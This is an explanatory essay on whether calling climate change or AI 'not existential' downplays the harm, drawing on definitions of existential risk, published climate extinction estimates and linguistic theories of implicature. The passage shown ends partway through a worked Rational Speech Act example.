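# Saying a catastrophe is less than existential without downplaying it: climate change and AI

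## What "existential" means and what it means to downplay a risk

Politicians, scientists and campaigners often call climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) existential threats. Some people who expect great harm from one or the other reject the phrase because they do not think the harm will end humanity. When they say so, many listeners take them to mean that the danger is small, or that the people it will hurt matter little. The resulting dispute is partly about how bad the danger is, but much of it is about what "existential" means and what a speaker conveys by denying that it applies.

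One such quarrel took place in May 2023, just after Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google to warn that AI could outstrip human intelligence and destroy humanity. On CNN, he said that the concerns of Timnit Gebru were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Gebru had lost her job as a researcher at Google in 2020 after refusing to withdraw a paper on the harm AI does to marginalized people. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and also a former Google employee, interpreted this as a rich man saying "Those aren't existential to me" about present harms that don't affect him. Margaret Mitchell, another researcher whom Google had forced out, complained to Fortune (2023) that Hinton was "skipping over all of those things to worry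 about something farther off".

Hinton had ranked one worry above another, but Whittaker took him to be saying whose lives count. His word "existentially" fits a technical sense of "existential" that philosophers developed in the early 2000s, while her reply fits an older, broader sense.

### The technical sense

The technical term goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity. An "endurable" danger leaves its targets able to recover or cope, while a "terminal" one annihilates them or cripples them for good. A stolen car is personal and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal. The bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition doesn't depend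 on probability, so a one-in-a-million chance of that outcome is still an existential risk, though a far smaller one than an even chance.

Bostrom classed moderate global warming as a global but endurable danger, along with worldwide recessions and a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years. To call a risk endurable, he wrote, is "evidently not to say that it is acceptable or not very serious". The same paper lists runaway warming among the ways intelligent life might go extinct. One cause can lead to both endurable and existential dangers, so whether "climate change" is existential depends on which outcome of it is meant.

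In a later version, Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, specified that the extinction must be premature and that the lost potential must be for desirable development. He also listed four ways to fail. Humanity may die out early. It may survive but stagnate permanently, for instance after a collapse from which it never recovers. It may reach technological maturity in a dismal and irreversible form, or reach it in a good form and later ruin its prospects. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defined existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which could come through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. New dark ages would not meet his definition, "terrible though they would be". Aird (2020), in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, points out that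 Ord deliberately left the threshold vague, requiring the loss of most of humanity's potential but not necessarily all of it.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Extinction risk is the part in which every human dies. The larger category also includes outcomes that might be nearly as bad for humanity's future. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of warming so extreme that it permanently and greatly reduces the number of people the Earth can support, without making humans die out any sooner. A global catastrophe does very great harm across the world, whether or not humanity recovers. According to the scholarly review *Extinction of the human species* (2025), global catastrophic risks have no "single crisp definition". Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited a book on them, would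 count a disaster with ten million deaths but not one with ten thousand.

Suppose a nuclear war kills nine people in ten and brings down every state, but the survivors' descendants rebuild over the next five hundred years. This would be a global catastrophe worse than anything in history, but not an existential one in Bostrom's or Ord's sense, because the loss would not be permanent. If civilisation never recovered, the same war would be an existential catastrophe, even though the people who lived through it suffered no more. Bostrom thought that a collapsed civilisation would probably recover, and he asked anyone who predicts a permanent collapse to explain why it would not.

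The survivors also could not know which of the two wars they had been through. Greaves makes the same point about a worldwide dictatorship, which might or might not last. She still thinks it reasonable to define existential catastrophe by how things actually turn out. Her worry is that helping a stranger across the road would then count as an existential catastrophe if, by some unforeseeable chain of events, it led to permanent tyranny a century later. So she also considers definitions based on expected value, on which an event counts if it drastically worsens the prospects of the future, judged by the odds at the time. On such a definition, the war might qualify on the day it happened, even if humanity later recovered against the odds. On either kind of definition, calling a disaster non-existential is a claim about the far future that implies almost nothing about how many people died. Some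 moral theories give the difference between the two endings enormous weight, but that takes an argument beyond the definition.

### Existential for whom?

In ordinary English the word is much older. Dictionary.com made "existential" its word of the year for 2019. beSpacific's *Dictionary.com Names ‘Existential’ 2019 Word of the Year* reprints the definition, which traces the word to the late 1600s and applies it to cases where the "very existence" of someone or something is at stake. That something can be almost anything. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *'Existential,' 'Climate Emergency' chosen as Words of the Year*, Joe Biden helped to drive searches for the word that year by calling Donald Trump an "existential threat" to decency.

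In *The existential risk space of climate change*, Huggel, Bouwer and colleagues (2022) base their working definition on this everyday sense. They define an existential risk as one that threatens the existence of a person, a community, a nation state or humanity. It must endanger survival or basic needs such as water, food, health and shelter. Damage to well-being does not normally qualify, but they allow exceptions, as with Indigenous people in the Andes who have said that their community would cease to exist if its glaciers disappeared. By this definition, the floods of 2021 were existential for some small communities in Germany but not for the country as a whole. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses the word in the same way when it describes sea-level rise as an existential threat to small island states.

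Bostrom uses "terminal" for what Huggel and colleagues call existential for a community. His grid of risks includes the destruction of a people, and he remarked that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, though not an existential risk, might be a "local terminal risk" for the cities it hit. The claim "climate change is not existential" is ambiguous unless the speaker says who is threatened, since it may be true of humanity and false of Kiribati. In MIT Climate's *Will climate change drive humans extinct or destroy civilization?* (2023), the MIT climate scientist Adam Schlosser said that the chances of human extinction were "very low, if not zero", but that the expected sea-level rise was an existential threat to island nations.

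Whittaker's objection to Hinton also depends on whom a risk is existential for. She was right that a risk has to be existential for someone, and that Hinton meant humanity. That doesn't mean every harm she had in mind is existential for somebody. Under the test that Huggel and colleagues propose, one would have to judge each harm separately. An automated decision that deprives a disabled person of food or shelter could qualify, but an insulting search result would not.

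People can also agree about the facts and still disagree about whether to call a risk "existential". Gizmodo's *Is Climate Change an Existential Threat?* put that question to several experts. The climatologist Michael Mann said there was no question that it is. He considered extinction very unlikely in all but the most severe scenarios, but found it easy to envision civilisation collapsing through conflict over food, water and space. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, also fears a collapse brought on by problems with farming, water and extreme weather, but he prefers the term "global catastrophic risk". He thinks it is an "abuse of the phrase" to apply "existential risk" to a world in which diminished survivors carry on, because existence has not been lost. The two answers don't contradict each other on any fact, but Mann would call a ruined civilisation with survivors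 an existential outcome and Baum would not.

Someone who takes "existential" literally can accuse a speaker of exaggerating when the speaker meant something weaker. Osaka and Yoder (2020), in *Climate change is a catastrophe. But is it an 'existential threat'?*, reported that Bernie Sanders, Elizabeth Warren and Joe Biden all described climate change as an "existential threat" during the 2020 Democratic primaries. *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* accuses such politicians of "outrageous hyperbole", assuming that they were predicting a likely end of humanity. The accusation is fair if they meant that, but not if they meant that warming threatens the existence of many communities.

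### Four claims in one sentence

"It is not existential" can stand for at least four claims, and evidence against one of them may leave the others untouched.

The boldest claim is that the worst outcome is impossible. After the UN climate conference of 2023, the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, wrote that "there is no scenario" in which humanity could not provide for the bulk of its basic needs. A few lines earlier it had written that "there is no evidence" that humanity's existence is at stake. That is a much weaker claim, since a lack of evidence for a disaster does not rule it out. The claim about scenarios would be refuted by a single credible path to disaster. Bostrom (in the 2013 paper) gives a general reason for caution. An analysis that yields a tiny probability may itself contain a mistake, and the chance of a mistake can easily exceed that probability. Suppose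 an analysis puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million. If there is one chance in a thousand that the analysis is badly wrong, and the true risk in that case is one in a hundred, the overall risk is about eleven in a million, of which about ten come from the possible mistake.

A more modest speaker claims only that the outcome is improbable. Schlosser's "very low, if not zero" leaves open whether extinction is improbable or impossible. The difference matters because an impossible extinction requires no precautions, while an improbable one is still a tail risk, an outcome of low probability and extreme severity, and people spend money to guard against those.

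Others mean that the danger contributes to the end of humanity only indirectly. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours takes roughly this view in *Climate change*. It finds nothing in the IPCC's report to suggest that warming will destroy civilisation, but says warming could "worsen other existential threats", including engineered pandemics, AI and nuclear war. An indirect contribution can still be large, for example if drought helps push two nuclear powers into war. For this reason, Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, think "is climate change an existential risk?" is a misguided question, and they complain that researchers answer no and then drop the subject. They would instead ask what is under threat (the species, or global industrial society) and how much climate change adds to the danger in a given scenario. They argue that three degrees of warming could be manageable in a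 cooperative world with good technology, but catastrophic in one full of conflict and distrust.

Finally, a speaker may object only to the word "existential", as Baum does, without expecting the coming century to go any better. A listener who hears only "it is not existential" cannot tell this speaker from the one who thinks disaster is impossible.

### Downplaying

Downplaying a harm means leading an audience to judge it as smaller or less important than the evidence supports. A speaker can do this unintentionally, and with true statements as well as false ones.

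Denying a harm, which means saying that it does not exist or will not happen, is different from downplaying it. When the harm is real, people who believe the denial will underrate it, but most downplaying involves no denial. For example, a manufacturer may admit that its product injures people but emphasize how few are injured.

Correcting an exaggeration is hard to tell from downplaying because both lower the audience's estimate of the risk. An exaggeration presents a harm as larger or more probable than the evidence supports. Whether a statement corrects or downplays depends on what the audience already believes. If a girl believes that warming will kill everyone by 2050, telling her "Climate change will not end humanity" brings her view closer to the evidence. A man who already thinks of warming as a nuisance may hear the same statement as permission to take it even less seriously, which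 would move his view further from the evidence.

Someone can rank one harm below another without saying how serious either is. Greaves writes that human extinction would probably lose far more value than the extinction of another species, but she adds in a footnote that this is "not, of course, to belittle" species conservation. Aird warns that "non-existential" does not mean "not important". Hinton also ranked harms in his remark on CNN, but the Fast Company interviewer told Whittaker that Hinton had "downplayed" Gebru's concerns. Whether he did depends on what viewers came to think of the harms she studies, and we can't tell that from his words alone.

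A true statement can mislead by omission. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that an infection will not kill him but does not mention that he will probably lose a leg. The patient goes home badly underestimating what is coming, because he took an answer about the worst outcome as a report on his condition. "Climate change will not end humanity" can mislead in the same way. It can also mislead because it is true of the species, and a listener may apply it to a country. In its answer, MIT Climate includes what that sentence omits, naming the people who stand to lose most and adding that the survival of civilisation would not make their loss hurt any less.

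Accusing someone of downplaying a risk also assumes a view of what the evidence supports, and researchers disagree about what it supports for the most extreme climate outcomes. MIT Climate points out that the IPCC's latest report does not list human extinction among the risks of warming. Beard and Kemp cite text-mining studies that found IPCC reports mention warming of at least 3 °C less often than its likelihood warrants, and they add that researchers have seldom studied how one climate disaster might set off others. If they are right, the IPCC's omission of extinction is less reassuring than it appears, and a speaker who relies on it may understate the danger in good faith.

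## Whether climate change threatens human extinction

Saying that climate change will not end humanity corrects an exaggeration only if it is true. Researchers have good evidence that warming will not kill everyone directly, through heat, flooding or failed harvests. They know much less about whether it could contribute to a war or a collapse that kills everyone. The best-known estimates of the total risk range from about one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand, and all rest heavily on judgment.

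### How hot it could get

In October 2026 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) projected that current policies would lead to 2.8 °C of warming by 2100, as Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reported. Countries' pledges would lower that only to 2.6 °C, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) also projected 2.8 °C under current policies, down from 3.1 °C in the previous edition. Even on the most ambitious pathway still available, warming would peak at 1.7–1.8 °C, according to the summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

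These are central estimates, and extinction would have to come from less likely, more extreme warming. John Halstead, who wrote a book-length report on climate change as part of the research for the longtermist book *What We Owe the Future*, used a similar central estimate of 2.7 °C in 2022. He put the chance of 4 °C on current policy at around 5% and of 6 °C at well below 1%. The chance of 6 °C once seemed higher than 10%, but since then clean technology has become cheap, climate policy has tightened, and scientists have narrowed their estimates of how much carbon dioxide warms the planet.

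How strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide is still uncertain. The IPCC's best estimate is that each doubling of carbon dioxide eventually warms the planet by 3 °C, and very high values are more probable than very low ones. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives an 18% chance that the true figure is above 4.5 °C. That looks high, because the main estimate in an assessment it cites, by Sherwood and colleagues, gives only a 5% chance of a figure above 4.7 °C. Less favourable assumptions raise that threshold to 5.7 °C.

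To find an upper bound, 80,000 Hours assumes people burn all the fossil fuel they could ever recover, which contains at most about 2,900 billion tonnes of carbon. Carbon dioxide would reach about 2,000 parts per million, roughly seven times the pre-industrial level. This would likely warm the planet by about 7 °C, with a one-in-six chance of more than 9 °C. In one simulation, the low clouds that shade much of the ocean break up at around 1,300 parts per million, letting in enough sunlight to add another 8 °C. Many scientists consider the model too simple to trust, but there is no consensus. Together, the emissions and the loss of clouds could cause about 13 °C of warming, which 80,000 Hours takes as the worst case.

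### Heat, runaway warming and rising seas

People cool themselves by sweating, but sweat evaporates poorly in humid air. Wet-bulb temperature is a measure that combines heat and humidity. When it stays above 35 °C, a person can't shed body heat and will die within hours, even in the shade. Sherwood and Huber reported in 2010 that wet-bulb temperatures never exceeded 31 °C at the time. They estimated that some regions would begin to pass 35 °C at about 7 °C of global warming. At 11–12 °C, those regions would expand to include the places where most people now live.

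Far less warming than that would do enormous harm. Today, 30 million people live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. Kemp and colleagues project that this number could reach around 2 billion by 2070, assuming high emissions and rapid population growth. But heat could cause extinction only if it made the whole planet unlivable, including the coldest inhabited regions and all air-conditioned buildings. 80,000 Hours argues that much of the Earth's land would remain habitable even at 13 °C of warming, and that people would have time to move and build because the warming would take decades.

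Runaway warming is the one route to extinction that would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. Venus may once have had an ocean. As the planet warmed, the water evaporated, and because water vapour traps heat, this caused more warming and more evaporation. The surface is now hot enough to melt lead. A 2012 review by Goldblatt and Watson concluded that carbon dioxide emissions probably could not set off the same process on Earth, even in principle. Halstead found that in models, runaway warming requires a carbon dioxide concentration of at least 3,000 parts per million, well above what burning all recoverable fossil fuel would produce. He adds that the Earth has been 17 °C hotter than now more than once without runaway warming.

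In the "Hothouse Earth" scenario, which Kemp and colleagues want scientists to study, thawing permafrost, dying forests and melting ice reinforce one another and push the planet into a much hotter state that people can't reverse. This could be a catastrophe for civilisation, but it is milder than a runaway greenhouse effect, which would boil the oceans away.

Both sides can cite the geological record. Kemp and colleagues note that climate change played a part in all five great mass extinctions, and that carbon is now entering the air at a geologically unprecedented rate. Halstead argues that hot or fast-warming periods in the past 145 million years did not bring ecological disaster, and suggests that the layout of the continents made earlier life more vulnerable. None of those episodes involved a species that had farms and air conditioning or depended on global supply chains.

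Sea-level rise is easier to dismiss as a cause of extinction. If all the polar ice melted, which would take centuries, the sea would rise by around 80 metres and flood fifty of the world's major cities, but 80,000 Hours points out that the vast majority of land would stay dry.

### Famine, war and cascading failures

More than 10 °C of warming would probably destroy farming in India and in places with a similar climate. One expert told 80,000 Hours that droughts and failed harvests in a world 13 °C warmer would kill hundreds of millions of people. With the warming that now seems likely, even if it reaches 4 °C, Halstead expects the average person to have more food than today because farms keep becoming more productive.

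Averages can hide bad years, though. Four countries supply 87% of the world's maize exports. Kemp and colleagues cite research estimating a 7% chance at 2 °C of warming, and an 86% chance at 4 °C, that all four lose more than 10% of their harvest in the same year. If such a shock led exporters to ban food exports, people in importing countries could starve even in a decade of record global food production. But even if a famine killed a billion people, billions would survive, so it would not by itself cause human extinction.

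War is the indirect route that worries researchers most, because it could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons. Halstead reports that scholars agree climate has so far been a much weaker cause of civil conflict than poverty or weak government. They disagree about its future effect, and few have studied whether warming could cause wars between states. Halstead finds it hard to see climate as an important driver of a war between the United States and Russia or China, but finds this more plausible for a war between India and Pakistan. 80,000 Hours describes how water shortages could contribute to such a war by raising tensions in Kashmir, but is unsure whether to believe this account.

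The chance that warming leads to human extinction through nuclear war is the chance that it causes a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened, multiplied by the chance that such a war kills everyone. If each were one in a hundred, the risk would be one in ten thousand. Nobody has good data for either number, and tripling both would make the risk nine times larger.

Kemp and colleagues are also concerned about failures that spread. A cyclone could knock out a region's electricity, and a heatwave could then kill people who would have survived with working fans. Lost harvests, debt and migration might strain many governments at once, much as the financial crisis of 2007–2008 spread from country to country. Warming could also be what they call a latent risk, a danger that stays dormant until something else goes wrong. For example, the survivors of a nuclear war would have to rebuild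 in a harsher climate and, as 80,000 Hours adds, perhaps without the easily burned fuels that powered industry the first time.

Attempts to stop the warming could also be dangerous. Governments might spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. If a war or societal collapse interrupted the spraying, the warming it had held back would return abruptly. Kemp and colleagues suggest that the spraying could improve the most likely outcome but make the worst case more severe.

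### The estimates

Three sources are prominent in the debate over how probable all this is. Their figures cover different outcomes, so they are not directly comparable.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from climate change in the next hundred years | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Halstead | Extinction from direct effects, over all time | Hard to get above 1 in 100,000 |
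| Halstead | Existential catastrophe from indirect effects | About 1 in 100,000; hard to get above 1 in 1,000 |
| 80,000 Hours | Extinction from direct effects | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 80,000 Hours | Extinction through other risks that climate change worsens | About 1 in 10,000 |

Ord's figure, from *The Precipice*, is a considered judgment rather than the output of a model. It covers unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction, and he warned that his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low.

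Halstead built several models. To estimate the direct risk, he combined emissions, the warming they would cause and the effects of that warming. For the indirect risk, he tried to quantify the ways climate change might lead to a war between great powers. He thinks quantifying the risks makes disagreements easier to locate, but concedes that there is almost no research on many of the inputs and that a number can give a false impression of precision.

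80,000 Hours calls both of its figures guesses. It reached the indirect one by assuming that climate change's contribution to other dangers is at most a few orders of magnitude larger than the direct risk. This is a weak method, because the direct harm an event does is a poor guide to what it sets off. The shots fired in Sarajevo in 1914 killed two people, and nobody could have estimated the scale of the First World War from that number. An earlier version of the profile put the direct risk at one in 10,000 and the indirect risk at one in 1,000, so the direct guess has since fallen by a factor of 100 and the indirect guess by a factor of 10.

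Despite these weaknesses, all three put humanity's chance of surviving climate change at roughly 99.9% or higher. That supports saying that climate change is very unlikely to end humanity, but not that it is impossible.

### The dispute over worst cases

In 2022, researchers debated in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* whether science pays enough attention to the worst outcomes of climate change. Kemp and colleagues opened the exchange by calling catastrophic climate change "a dangerously underexplored topic". They argued that nobody has done the work needed to estimate the chance of extinction, and they did not estimate it themselves. They proposed an IPCC special report and a research programme on mass death, fragile societies and cascading crises.

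Kemp and colleagues' evidence included the text-mining studies of IPCC reports that Beard and Kemp also cited, and a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health. Only 189 of those papers, or 9%, discussed more extreme health effects or systemic risks such as famine and conflict. They blamed the neglect partly on the Paris Agreement, which drew research towards 1.5 °C and 2 °C of warming, and partly on scientists' fear of seeming alarmist.

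Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that researchers should study catastrophic outcomes and that society should make avoiding them a priority, but denied that science neglects them. By their count, the scenarios with the highest emissions, which many experts now consider implausible, made up about half of all scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on climate impacts. They also objected to the scenario behind the projection of 2 billion people in extreme heat, because it assumes heavy coal use in 2100 and no climate policy.

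Burgess and colleagues proposed 2.1–3.5 °C of warming by 2100 as a more plausible high-end scenario. In economic models, that much warming causes damage equal to 2% to 15% of world output, while income per person more than doubles in most countries even under pessimistic growth assumptions. They accepted that severe local harm was likely in this range and that low-probability global catastrophes still deserved study. But they warned that exaggerated fears have done harm before, as when predictions of disastrous overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy.

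In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues conceded that emissions as high as those in the disputed scenarios "appear unlikely", but maintained that the temperatures could still occur if the planet responds more strongly than expected or if emissions continue for longer. They also rejected the count of scenarios, since a scenario describes emissions and is not an assessment of extreme risk. Both counts could be accurate, because a study that uses the highest-emissions scenario to project wheat yields in 2040 adds to Burgess and colleagues' tally without showing what happens to a society at 4 °C.

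The main point of the reply was that high warming and catastrophe are different things. Whether a catastrophe happens depends on five factors: emissions, the planet's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies and how people react. A moderate rise in temperature could therefore end in catastrophe if societies are fragile enough. Kemp and colleagues illustrated this by supposing that each factor independently has a 99% chance of turning out non-catastrophic. The chance that all five do is then 0.99 to the fifth power, or about 95%, which leaves about a 5% chance of catastrophe.

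The 5% depends on the assumed 99% per layer. With 99.9%, the risk falls to 0.5%. The calculation also assumes that a bad outcome in any one layer is enough, but a sturdy society might cope with strong warming. If a catastrophe required all five layers to go wrong, the same 1% chances would give a risk of one in ten billion. That is unrealistically low, because a failure in one layer makes failures in others more likely, as when failed harvests weaken a government. The true risk presumably lies between the two figures, and neither calculation can show where. Even the 5% is an estimate of catastrophe, not extinction. *Climate Endgame* defines catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply.

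### What a low estimate leaves out

Many of the reassuring numbers come from models that translate warming into economic losses, typically by adding up estimated damage to crops, coasts, health and working hours. Halstead reports that additive models of this kind put the loss from 4 °C of warming at around 5% of world output, while some statistical models, which he trusts less, put it nearer 25%. He acknowledges that even the best additive models omit tipping points, possible effects on long-run growth, and conflict.

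Because the models leave out wars, failed states and export bans, they can't predict whether warming will cause them. Their estimates may be accurate when none of these happen, but a projected loss of 5% of output is not evidence for or against societal collapse. Halstead thinks that at plausible levels of warming the missing effects are probably too small to cancel out rising living standards, and that other causes of war matter much more.

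80,000 Hours also argues against worrying too much about what the models miss, because the unknowns should mostly cancel out. The IPCC considered whether unknown processes might make the planet more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it estimated, and decided that its separate lines of evidence were unlikely all to be wrong in the same direction. This is a good argument about temperature, where scientists can check physical theory against modern measurements and the distant past. It is much weaker for societies, since nobody has observed an industrial civilisation under several degrees of warming. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that other effects are harder to predict than temperature, but doubts that this raises the direct risk of extinction.

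The gap in the models matters most for disasters that stop short of extinction. 80,000 Hours also considers it very unlikely that climate change will kill more than a tenth of humanity, and guesses that deaths would almost certainly stay below a billion even in the worst 1% of scenarios. It says it has thought less about this question, and it relies mainly on the same reasons as before: many people will still have habitable land and be able to grow food. Those are strong reasons to expect some people to survive, but they don't show that nearly everyone would. If the planet could feed only a billion people, humanity would avoid extinction, but more than seven billion people could still die.

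## How listeners get from "not existential" to "not serious"

"Climate change will not end humanity" leaves open how bad things will get short of extinction, so a listener who is reassured by it has inferred something beyond its literal meaning. People make such inferences all the time, and they are usually right to, because speakers expect them to.

### Why deny it, and why say only that?

An implicature, loosely, is what a listener infers from a speaker's choice to say something, beyond what the words state. The philosopher H. P. Grice, who introduced the term, used it only for what the speaker means. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies that she has to work. She hasn't said that she will miss the party, but Alan will take her to mean it. Listeners can also infer things the speaker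 never meant, which causes much of the trouble with "not existential".

Grice's explanation was that people expect each other to cooperate. A cooperative speaker tells the truth, gives as much information as the conversation needs, keeps to the point and speaks clearly. When a remark seems to fall short, the listener looks for something the speaker might believe that would make sense of it. Barb's job is relevant to the party only if it keeps her away, so the listener infers that it does.

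A speaker has a reason to deny something only if somebody has said it or might think it, so listeners try to work out who that is. If a pilot announces that the left engine is not on fire, the passengers will wonder who thought it was. When a politician says that climate change is not existential, listeners look for the people she is contradicting. The obvious candidates are those who call for drastic action, so she sounds like their opponent.

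People do use negative phrases to disagree with higher estimates. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which people put a 30% probability into words. They more often called the event "unlikely" if someone had just estimated 50%, and more often said there was "a chance" if the previous estimate was 10%. So a listener who hears "unlikely" as disagreement with someone gloomier is often right, but is wrong to assume that the gloomier person must be a campaigner. A teacher may say it to reassure a terrified pupil, and still strongly support climate action.

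Listeners also notice what a speaker leaves out. Grice imagined a teacher who, when writing about a student applying for a philosophy job, says only that the student's English is excellent and his attendance regular. Nothing in the letter is critical, but the reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy, because the teacher would have mentioned it if he were. Similarly, if someone's only comment on climate change is that humanity will survive, they seem to have no serious harm to report.

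But the same reasoning also supports the opposite conclusion. If the speaker thought the damage would be mild, she could have said so, and she didn't. Perhaps the most reassuring thing she can honestly say is that humanity will survive.

Critics of Grice have made this objection more generally. "Some athletes smoke" usually implies that not all of them do. By Grice's reasoning, it should also imply that "several athletes smoke" is false, since "several" would have been more informative than "some", but nobody hears it that way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the reasoning looks convincing only because we already know which conclusion is right. Leaving something out can also signal ignorance. If I ask where your friend lives and you say "somewhere in the South of France", I will conclude that you don't know the town. A speaker who says only that humanity will survive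 may not know how bad things will be short of extinction.

How a listener interprets an omission therefore depends on what they expected the speaker to say. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) tested this with a game in which participants judged whether five hidden sticks were longer or shorter than five inches on average. Two contestants could see all the sticks, and each could reveal one. One contestant won a reward if the participant chose "longer", and the other if the participant chose "shorter". Suppose the contestant arguing for "longer" reveals a six-inch stick. Taken at face value, this is weak evidence for "longer", but a contestant who had a nine-inch stick would surely have shown that instead.

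Before the game, the researchers asked participants which stick they thought a contestant would choose to show. Of the 723 who completed the task, 485 expected the contestant to show the strongest evidence available. When these people saw a weak stick, their average judgment moved against the contestant who had shown it, to about 35 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The average for the other 238 stayed at 50.

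If people interpret claims about disasters the way they interpret evidence about sticks, the same sentence will have different effects depending on who says it. Listeners expect a climate campaigner to make the strongest case for alarm, so if she says that warming could be terrible but will not end humanity, they may conclude that the case is weaker than they thought. They expect an oil executive to be as reassuring as he can, so if the most reassuring thing he says is that humanity will survive, a careful listener should be more worried than before. The speaker's knowledge also matters. Barnett and colleagues describe a related model of faint praise in which silence counts against someone only if the speaker would have known of something better to say. Similarly, a listener can infer more when a climate scientist doesn't mention famine than when a novelist doesn't.

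A speaker can cancel most implicatures by adding a few words. Barb could have said that she has to work but might get away early. Similarly, a speaker who says "Climate change will not end humanity, but it could starve hundreds of millions of people" keeps listeners from inferring that climate change isn't serious.

### Phrases that argue for a conclusion

Grice traced these inferences to the situation in which people talk. The French linguists Jean-Claude Anscombre and Oswald Ducrot thought some of them come from the words themselves. Suppose twelve of a town's hundred doctors would stay through an epidemic. "A few doctors would stay" and "few doctors would stay" both fit that number, but the first offers some hope, while the second is a reason to send help.

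In *Slovenian Lectures*, Ducrot compares "thrifty" with "avaricious". Both words can describe the same man who spends very little. It is natural to say you like him because he is thrifty, but very odd to say you like him because he is avaricious, even if you admire exactly how he spends. From cases like this, Ducrot concludes that "argumentation is written into the language-system itself".

When "but" joins two facts, their order can change what a listener concludes. *Few or several* (2023), a study that builds on Anscombre and Ducrot's theory, gives the example of someone who needs to clean the house but is very tired, which suggests that the house will stay dirty. If the person is very tired but needs to clean the house, the cleaning will probably get done. Similarly, "climate change will kill millions, but it will not end humanity" reports the same facts as "climate change will not end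 humanity, but it will kill millions", but only the second sounds like the start of a call to action.

Listeners usually take "not existential" on its own as a reason to do less. "It is not existential, so we can wait" is easy to follow, even for someone who thinks it is terrible advice, while "It is not existential, so we must act now" sounds like a mistake. But the second sentence makes sense as a reply to doomism, the belief that action is pointless because catastrophe can no longer be prevented. For someone who has given up, learning that humanity will survive is a reason to try again. So whether the phrase supports doing less or more depends partly on what the listener already believes, although Ducrot's account might suggest that the language alone determines it.

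### A worked illustration

An example with invented numbers can show how much each of these inferences contributes to the dismissive reading. A listener thinks climate change has a 0.2 probability of turning out to be mild, 0.3 of being serious, 0.4 of being catastrophic and 0.1 of being existential. A speaker she trusts then tells her that it is "not existential".

If she takes the words literally, she rules out the last possibility and keeps the others in the same proportions. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.9, so she divides each by 0.9 and gets 0.22 for mild, 0.33 for serious and 0.44 for catastrophic. Every remaining level, including catastrophe, has become slightly more probable.

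Next, suppose the listener asks why the speaker chose those words. Linguists and psychologists often model this reasoning with the Rational Speech Act framework. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains it with three shapes: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker must pick out one of them with a single word, and says "blue". That fits two of the shapes, but a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only one. The listener therefore leans towards the blue square, giving it a probability of 0.6 against 0.4 for the blue circle.

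The calculation for "not existential" works the same way. Suppose that the speaker knows the true level and could have named it exactly, by saying "mild", "serious", "catastrophic" or "existential". He chooses among the true descriptions in proportion to how much probability a literal-minded listener would give to the right level after hearing each one. (This assumes that all the descriptions are equally easy to say and sets the model's measure of how strictly the speaker picks the best one to 1.)

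If the truth is "mild", the literal listener would guess it with probability 1 after hearing "mild" and 0.22 after hearing "not existential". The speaker would therefore say "not existential" with probability 0.22 / (1 + 0.22), or about 0.18. That probability rises to 0.33 / 1.33, or about 0.25, if the truth is "serious", and to 0.44 / 1.44, or about 0.31, if it is "catastrophic".

Our listener multiplies each of these by how probable she thought that level was to begin with:

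- Mild: 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.036
- Serious: 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075
- Catastrophic: 0.4 × 0.31 = 0.123

Dividing each product by their total, and rounding only at the end, gives 0.16, 0.32 and 0.52. Thinking about the speaker's choice of words has raised our listener's probability of catastrophe from 0.44, on the literal reading, to 0.52. The literal listener already considered catastrophe the likeliest of the three remaining levels, so the vague phrase is a better hint at catastrophe than at the others. Scontras and colleagues usually give the literal listener no prior opinion. The phrase would then hint at all three levels equally, and our listener's probabilities would be 0.22, 0.33 and 0.44, as on the literal reading.

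Nothing so far has produced the dismissive reading, which requires the listener to consider which question the speaker is answering. Scontras and colleagues give the example of a customer who complains of paying a million dollars for a coffee. Listeners don't believe the figure, so they conclude that he is telling them how he feels about the price, which was presumably high. Similarly, "not existential" might answer the question "Will humanity survive?" or "Do we need to act urgently?"

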